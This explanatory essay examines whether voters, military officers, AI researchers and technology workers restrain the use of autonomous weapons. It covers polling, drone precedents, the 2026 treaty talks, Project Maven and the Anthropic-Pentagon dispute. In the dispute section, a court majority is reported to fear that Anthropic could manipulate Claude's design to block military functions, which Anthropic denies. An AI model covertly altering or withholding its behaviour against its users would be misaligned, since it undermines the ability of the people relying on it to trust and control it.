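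Charli Carpenter, who ran the 2013 survey, thinks researchers can measure public conscience if they ask people for their reasons. On Duck of Minerva, she argued that the clause concerns what people believe is right, not what they would accept for pragmatic reasons. She drew a comparison with torture, which some Americans will approve of if a pollster describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works. She took this as evidence of how people abandon their moral views under pressure, not of what those views are. Opponents in her survey mostly gave moral reasons and supporters mostly didn't, as she reported for Good Authority, so she concluded that public conscience was not split even if opinion might be.

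Horowitz, whose favourable scenarios had raised support for the weapons, replied that nothing in the clause limits conscience to moral beliefs of this kind. He argued that moral judgement can involve weighing costs and benefits, unless one reads the clause as forbidding people to judge actions by their consequences. He also thought that anybody claiming to speak for humanity, for or against a weapon, should meet a high standard of evidence, and that opinion which changes with how the question is framed doesn't meet it.

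Carpenter has the stronger argument about protecting one's own troops. Wanting your own side to survive is a respectable reason to support a weapon, but it isn't obviously what the drafters meant by conscience. Her definition also helps Horowitz, though, because she accepts that favouring autonomous weapons to spare civilians is a moral argument, not a pragmatic one. In the experiment by Rosendorf and his colleagues, most Americans picked the autonomous drone once they read that it was less likely to hit villagers by mistake. By Carpenter's definition, many of them were following their consciences. Hardly anyone in her 2013 survey believed that the weapons would spare civilians, so conscience was a reason to oppose them, but that might change if the technology improves.

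In a comment on one of Carpenter's earlier posts on Duck of Minerva, a reader said he would give more weight to what states believe the law requires than to the voice of the people. Carpenter answered that the drafters probably meant the humane instincts of the masses to check the calculations of political and military elites. If she is right, it makes little sense to let governments decide what the public conscience is, though a rule that governments never recognise does little to check them.

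The fourth premise, that conscience condemns the weapons, overstates the agreement. Most people oppose them in most surveyed countries, though not in India. In July 2018 Human Rights Watch counted 26 governments in favour of a pre-emptive ban, and added that almost every state at the CCW's April meeting had stressed the need for human control over force. It treated a requirement for "meaningful human control" as equivalent to a ban, but many governments don't. They may think that a commander who sets the area, the time and the type of target is in control, even if a machine picks the particular tank.

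Widespread moral unease is therefore a reason for governments to write rules on autonomous weapons, and perhaps for judges to resolve doubts in favour of human control, but the evidence does not show that the weapons are illegal.

### How voters could restrain a government

A government that feels no legal pressure may still worry about its voters. Public opinion could influence decisions about weapons through elections, if voters choose candidates who share their views. Leaders could also avoid a decision because they expect to be blamed for it later, or parliaments could refuse to fund the weapons.

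The best evidence that politicians respond to public opinion comes from Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a crisis in which the country might use force, and randomly varied what the members read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage. In separate experiments, Israeli and American citizens chose between hypothetical parties or candidates, and security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy did.

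This evidence is valuable because politicians are hard to recruit for experiments, and most earlier work had to infer their motives from what they did. But a decision to go to war is among the most visible in politics, while a decision to let a drone finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot might be a software update within a programme that parliament funded years before. Voters can't punish a decision they haven't noticed, and most Americans had barely heard of even the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Public opinion more plausibly influences such decisions through the reaction ministers expect, since a minister can fear the headlines after a massacre even if nobody is paying attention now.

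Deference to the military could weaken the effect further. *No Right to Be Wrong*, by Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport (2021), reports a June 2019 survey in which Americans were extraordinarily deferential to the military's judgement about when to use force. People who defer to generals on that question will probably also defer to them on which weapons to use. If generals said that autonomous weapons were necessary, some of the opposition in the polls would presumably disappear, though deference would strengthen the opposition if they said the weapons were dangerous. Deference also has limits. In the YouGov poll on military use of AI tools, more Americans sided with the companies than with the military.

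### The precedent of drones

Armed drones are the obvious precedent for autonomous weapons. They were also new, people found them sinister, and human rights groups campaigned against how governments used them. The United States kept using them, but that may not prove that public opinion doesn't matter.

Most Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Pew Research Center polls found 56% approval in February 2013 and 58% in May 2015. Sarah Kreps' experiments suggest that some of that approval came from the wording. A question about strikes on "extremists" implies that the missiles hit the right people. Still, a president who looked at the polls would have concluded that the public permitted the strikes.

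*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, brings together experiments on why drones might be easier to support. Americans were somewhat more willing to back military action with drones than action that put ground troops at risk, though the effects varied with the circumstances and the aim of the mission. Critics fear that autonomous weapons would likewise make it easier to win public support for war. They might, but remote-controlled drones already keep the pilot out of danger, so making them autonomous would add less support than it seems. The political gain would be greatest where autonomous weapons replaced soldiers on the ground.

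American drone strikes in Pakistan fell from more than 120 in 2010 to fewer than 50 in 2012, according to the think tank New America. In May 2013 President Obama announced tighter rules for strikes outside active war zones, including a requirement of "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. Majority opinion at home can't explain these changes, because most Americans favoured the strikes throughout. More likely causes are Pakistan's anger, a shortage of senior al-Qaeda targets, the coming withdrawal from Afghanistan, and criticism from lawyers, rights groups and allies that officials found increasingly hard to ignore. President Trump loosened the rules in 2017 and President Biden tightened them in 2022. Public opinion played no obvious part in either decision.

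In a 2013 Gallup poll, 65% of Americans supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists abroad, but only 13% supported strikes inside the United States on American citizens suspected of terrorism. That March, Senator Rand Paul held the Senate floor for nearly 13 hours over whether the government could carry out such strikes at home. The attorney general then stated that the president had no authority to use an armed drone against an American on American soil who was not engaged in combat. The government gave way on a use of drones that the public opposed, but as far as anyone knows, it had not planned any such strikes.

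Opinion abroad was far more negative. Pew found in 2014 that majorities or pluralities in 39 of 44 countries disapproved of American drone strikes. That disapproval had some indirect influence, because the United States needed other countries' bases and airspace. But foreigners don't vote in American elections, and the strikes continued.

So the American case can't show whether a hostile public restrains its own government's use of drones. Germany is a better test, because about two-thirds of Germans disapproved of the American strikes in 2014, while their defence ministry had wanted armed drones since about 2012. In 2018 Germany agreed to lease Israeli Heron TP drones, which can carry weapons, but it leased them unarmed because the governing parties had agreed that parliament must first debate the legal and ethical questions. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the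 coalition, refused to arm them, and their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans warned of a thin line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick. The next coalition, led by the Social Democrats, agreed in November 2021 to allow armed drones. Parliament's budget committee approved the missiles in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

For most of a decade, this constraint kept the German military from getting a weapon it wanted, though it is less clear that the public imposed it. The immediate obstacle was one party with a strong pacifist wing and a veto within the coalition, and Germans who disapproved of American strikes in Yemen did not necessarily oppose using armed drones to protect a German patrol in Mali. Still, the party would have found it harder to hold out if its voters had strongly wanted armed drones. The delay also depended on Germany feeling safe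 enough to wait. The 2021 coalition agreement allowed armed drones but rejected lethal weapons entirely beyond human control, so German politicians seem to have accepted armed drones partly by distinguishing them from fully autonomous weapons.

### The treaty talks

If public opinion strongly restrained governments, its effect would probably show in the treaty talks, where making a promise is easier than giving up a weapon already in service. Most governments do want rules. A 2026 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), though the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding. Fewer states support a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the CCW conference in November, a clear majority of the CCW's 128 members, but The Science Diplomat describes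 them more cautiously, as states that supported such an instrument or were open to one.

In September, before the conference, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW start negotiating rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the powerful countries reluctant to accept binding rules. Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines.

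In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed during the conference's final night. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. The majority first proposed to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", whose legal force would be decided later. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

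The states now have until 2028 to do so, and the result may or may not bind them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while conceding that the glass might be half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal by the end of 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, in a statement that the law professor Andreas Ziegler reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). That assessment is fair if the alternative was no mandate at all, but any one country can still block the outcome, and the countries most likely to block it gave up very little.

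Public opinion is a poor guide to which governments obstruct binding rules. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, Russians were the most opposed to autonomous weapons of any public surveyed, at 69%. Russia's government has little reason to fear its voters, so this mismatch may reflect Russia's politics more than the general influence of public opinion. But the American government does face elections, and it resists binding rules even though most Americans oppose deploying the weapons. Policy matched opinion more closely in Belgium. A poll released there in July 2018 found 60% in favour of supporting a ban, Belgium's parliament called for one that same month, and Belgium was among the seven countries behind the 2026 proposal. However, Belgium was giving up much less than Russia or the United States would have.

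Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one without the countries that object, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The landmine treaty's preamble cites the role of public conscience, "as evidenced by the call for a total ban". The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined but decided to leave in 2025, while neighboring Russia was at war.

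## What officers, AI researchers and technology workers think and have refused to do

Voters can only act through a government, and they seldom notice decisions about weapons software. But an officer who distrusts an autonomous weapon can leave it switched off, and an engineer can decline to build it. A fairly small group of officers or engineers could therefore delay a military's use of these weapons even if the public supports it, provided the military can't easily replace them.

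### Officers and cadets

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, people with military ties opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. The best later American evidence comes from two experiments that Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The military will draw future generals and admirals from this group.

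Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which each officer read nine scenarios about the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and he converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. He defines trust as a decision to use the technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

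Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. Both figures are above the middle of the scale, so the average officer leaned towards trusting even full autonomy, though less so when the machine carried out strikes. Precision mattered about as much as shared control, and trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. Civilian deaths mattered far more, lowering trust to 0.47 when they were most numerous. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no significant difference.

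The officers therefore resemble the civilians who switched drones in Rosendorf's experiment, in that much of their distrust is conditional. One officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. But another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The sample was small. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, apparently describing the same study, reports nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings, and warns that the sample doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

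Lushenko's other experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), measured officers' trust in military AI separately from their support for using it. Officers read about AI used for either battlefield tactics or strategy, overseen by either humans or machines. They had the least trust in machine-supervised strategy. Machine-supervised tactics came closest to an autonomous weapon, though Lushenko describes this category partly as machines directing human soldiers. Officers' support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it. He suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences, perhaps because senior leaders believe that speed will decide future wars. If so, distrust is a poor guide to what officers will refuse, because they may want the military to have a weapon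 even if they expect it to be unreliable.

The largest survey of future officers is Australian. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 cadets and midshipmen whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission" (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human controlled every function. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within a set area, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing.

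Galliott and Wyatt write that a "significant majority" of cadets would be unwilling to deploy alongside a fully autonomous weapon, but their own figures contradict this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. Most cadets didn't say they were willing, but many of them were unsure.

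The cadets' reasons were mostly practical. Targeting accuracy was an important factor for some 86% of them and safety for 83%, compared with 59% for accountability. An unwilling cadet may simply fear being shot by the autonomous weapon. That is a sensible reason not to stand next to one, but it wouldn't stop the same cadet from sending one out alone.

Later researchers didn't find the strong military opposition seen in Carpenter's 2013 survey, but their results don't refute it either. Carpenter asked about opposition, while they asked about trust, support or willingness to deploy, and didn't ask civilians the same questions. In a newer study, researchers compared the views of 236 West Point cadets with those of 702 demographically similar members of the public, according to Defense One (2026), but they asked about AI that advises commanders, not about weapons.

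There is also no well-known case of officers refusing to use an autonomous weapon. Officers have to obey lawful orders, so they would risk punishment by refusing openly and are more likely to refuse quietly. Galliott and Wyatt warn that a unit that doesn't trust a machine will probably ignore it or leave it behind, even if doctrine calls for using it. That could constrain the military, but better testing and training might remove the constraint.

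### AI researchers and engineers

AI researchers have expressed much stronger opposition. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. Respondents rated their support for other researchers in their country working on military AI, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

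| Application | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Among opponents of work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such a project themselves if their own organisation took it on, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. The latter group made up 31% of everyone asked. Fewer than 1% of opponents said they would do nothing.

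There are good reasons to doubt that a lab would lose nearly a third of its leading researchers, which would put it in serious trouble. The survey answer "resign or threaten to resign" combines people who would leave with people who would only threaten to. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did were more likely than the others to work in universities, which are less likely than companies to take on a weapons contract. Respondents also risked nothing by saying they would resign.

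Surveys of the wider workforce found less hostility to the military itself. CSET's *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 38% of American AI professionals felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative. The think tank RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers in 2020–21. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, yet nearly 90% of respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and NATO allies against aggression. Most engineers evidently object to particular uses, so a company can keep most of its staff content by accepting logistics work from the military and declining weapons work.

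All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the boom in military AI contracts, so they are better evidence of opinion around the time of the first big employee protest than of opinion in 2026.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software picked out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, and human analysts decided what to do with the information. Maven could help people find targets, but it was not an autonomous weapon. Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology.

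In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned, according to press reports. In early June Google told its staff that it would not renew the military contract they had protested, which ran until 2019. A week later it published AI principles, pledging not to build AI for weapons but saying it would keep working with the military in other areas. Zhang and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the petition. Of the researchers they surveyed in 2019, 59% approved of the withdrawal and 9% opposed it.

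A dozen resignations among thousands of signatories is a far smaller share than the 31% in the survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because Maven wasn't an autonomous weapon and Google gave way before most employees had to choose. Still, the episode suggests that refusal works mainly as a threat. Google needed its engineers for its other work and the contract was tiny by its standards, so a credible risk of losing even some of them was enough to make it give way.

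The Pentagon didn't depend on Google to the same extent. Other contractors carried on, the most important of which became Palantir, a data company that readily took military work. By 2024 American forces were using Maven to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That year Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million to extend it.

The protest changed Google's policy and moved the work to other companies. The handover may have delayed the work somewhat, but there is little sign of a lasting delay.

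In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. The company had been free to drop the pledge at any time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

### Later protests at Google and Microsoft

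In February 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headsets for the US Army, objecting that their work would help soldiers kill. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected. Two years later the army gave Microsoft a contract to produce the headsets, worth up to $21.9 billion.

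The project slowed because soldiers who tried the headsets reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, not because employees had objected on moral grounds. Congress refused most of the money the army had requested to buy more headsets in 2023.

In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract continued. In 2025 Microsoft also fired employees who had protested against the Israeli military's use of its cloud. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Protesters had pressed the company for months, but the newspaper's evidence seems to have been decisive. The unit reportedly moved the data elsewhere. These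 cases show how much bargaining power the workers have, but since none of the contracts was for an autonomous weapon, they don't show how workers would respond to one that was.

Technology workers' power over their employers seems to have declined since 2018. Technology companies have laid off many people, which makes threats to resign less effective, and military contracts are now worth much more to the companies.

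The public cases may understate the effect of employees' objections, because a company that expects objections can choose not to bid. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some AI companies cite employees' or investors' ethical concerns as a reason not to compete for Pentagon work, but that there is little research on this beyond anecdotal case studies. A contract that one company avoids usually goes to another, so even many quiet refusals might not leave the Pentagon short of suppliers.

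### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a refusal came from the management of an AI company, Anthropic, and not just from its employees. Anthropic was willing to do military work. In mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The military used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on classified networks, and Palantir had built Claude into Maven.

Anthropic's terms still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept this language. Amodei refused on 26 February.

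Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depended on the current state of the technology. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by the digital rights group Access Now, that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to help make the technology reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

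The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, gave the example of missile defence, where there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two men's emails, later released in court, show a dispute over these guardrails, not over the military's access to Claude.

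The Pentagon has a strong argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and no commander wants to discover a supplier's restrictions during an attack. But the law is a weak safeguard. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's own policy allows them after senior officials have reviewed them. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore have left the Pentagon free to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, whatever it intended at the time. Anthropic was also in a good position to know what its product couldn't do reliably.

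The government then went much further than cancelling the contract. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. (Half of the Americans who had heard of the dispute regarded penalising the company as government overreach, ITIF found.)

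The two courts disagreed, although they were considering different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Her order blocked the punishment, but Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that it left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions. Anthropic had denied that it could tamper with a model already running on the military's systems.

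On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the Pentagon can still exclude Claude going into December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

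### What the rival companies agreed to

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said that it shared Anthropic's concerns, but its contract has much weaker wording on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This adds very little to the Pentagon's existing rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud, and not on the weapons themselves, would also be a practical safeguard.

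Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. After the criticism, the two added more explicit language against domestic surveillance but left the clause on autonomous weapons largely unchanged. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their company to stay out of classified military work, but Google reportedly signed an agreement allowing use for any lawful government purpose.

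By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. The original deadline was 2 September, so replacing Claude on classified systems was on course to take about seven months, only a few weeks longer than planned.

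Anthropic's refusal moved the work to its competitors and inconvenienced the Pentagon, but it probably did little to slow the development of autonomous weapons. Claude is a large language model that runs in data centres, while a drone that has to find a target after losing its radio link needs small, fast software on board, which other companies already make. The refusal did keep Anthropic's product out of such weapons, and it forced the Pentagon to say publicly that it wanted humans involved.

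Anthropic's refusal would have had more effect if the other companies had refused too. The four had most of the leading American models, and the Pentagon could hardly have labelled them all security risks without losing access to the technology. But each company stood to gain if a rival dropped out, and all of them could see from Anthropic's designation what might happen if they refused. If Anthropic wins in the appeals court, refusing will be less risky for the next company, but the Pentagon could still buy from another.
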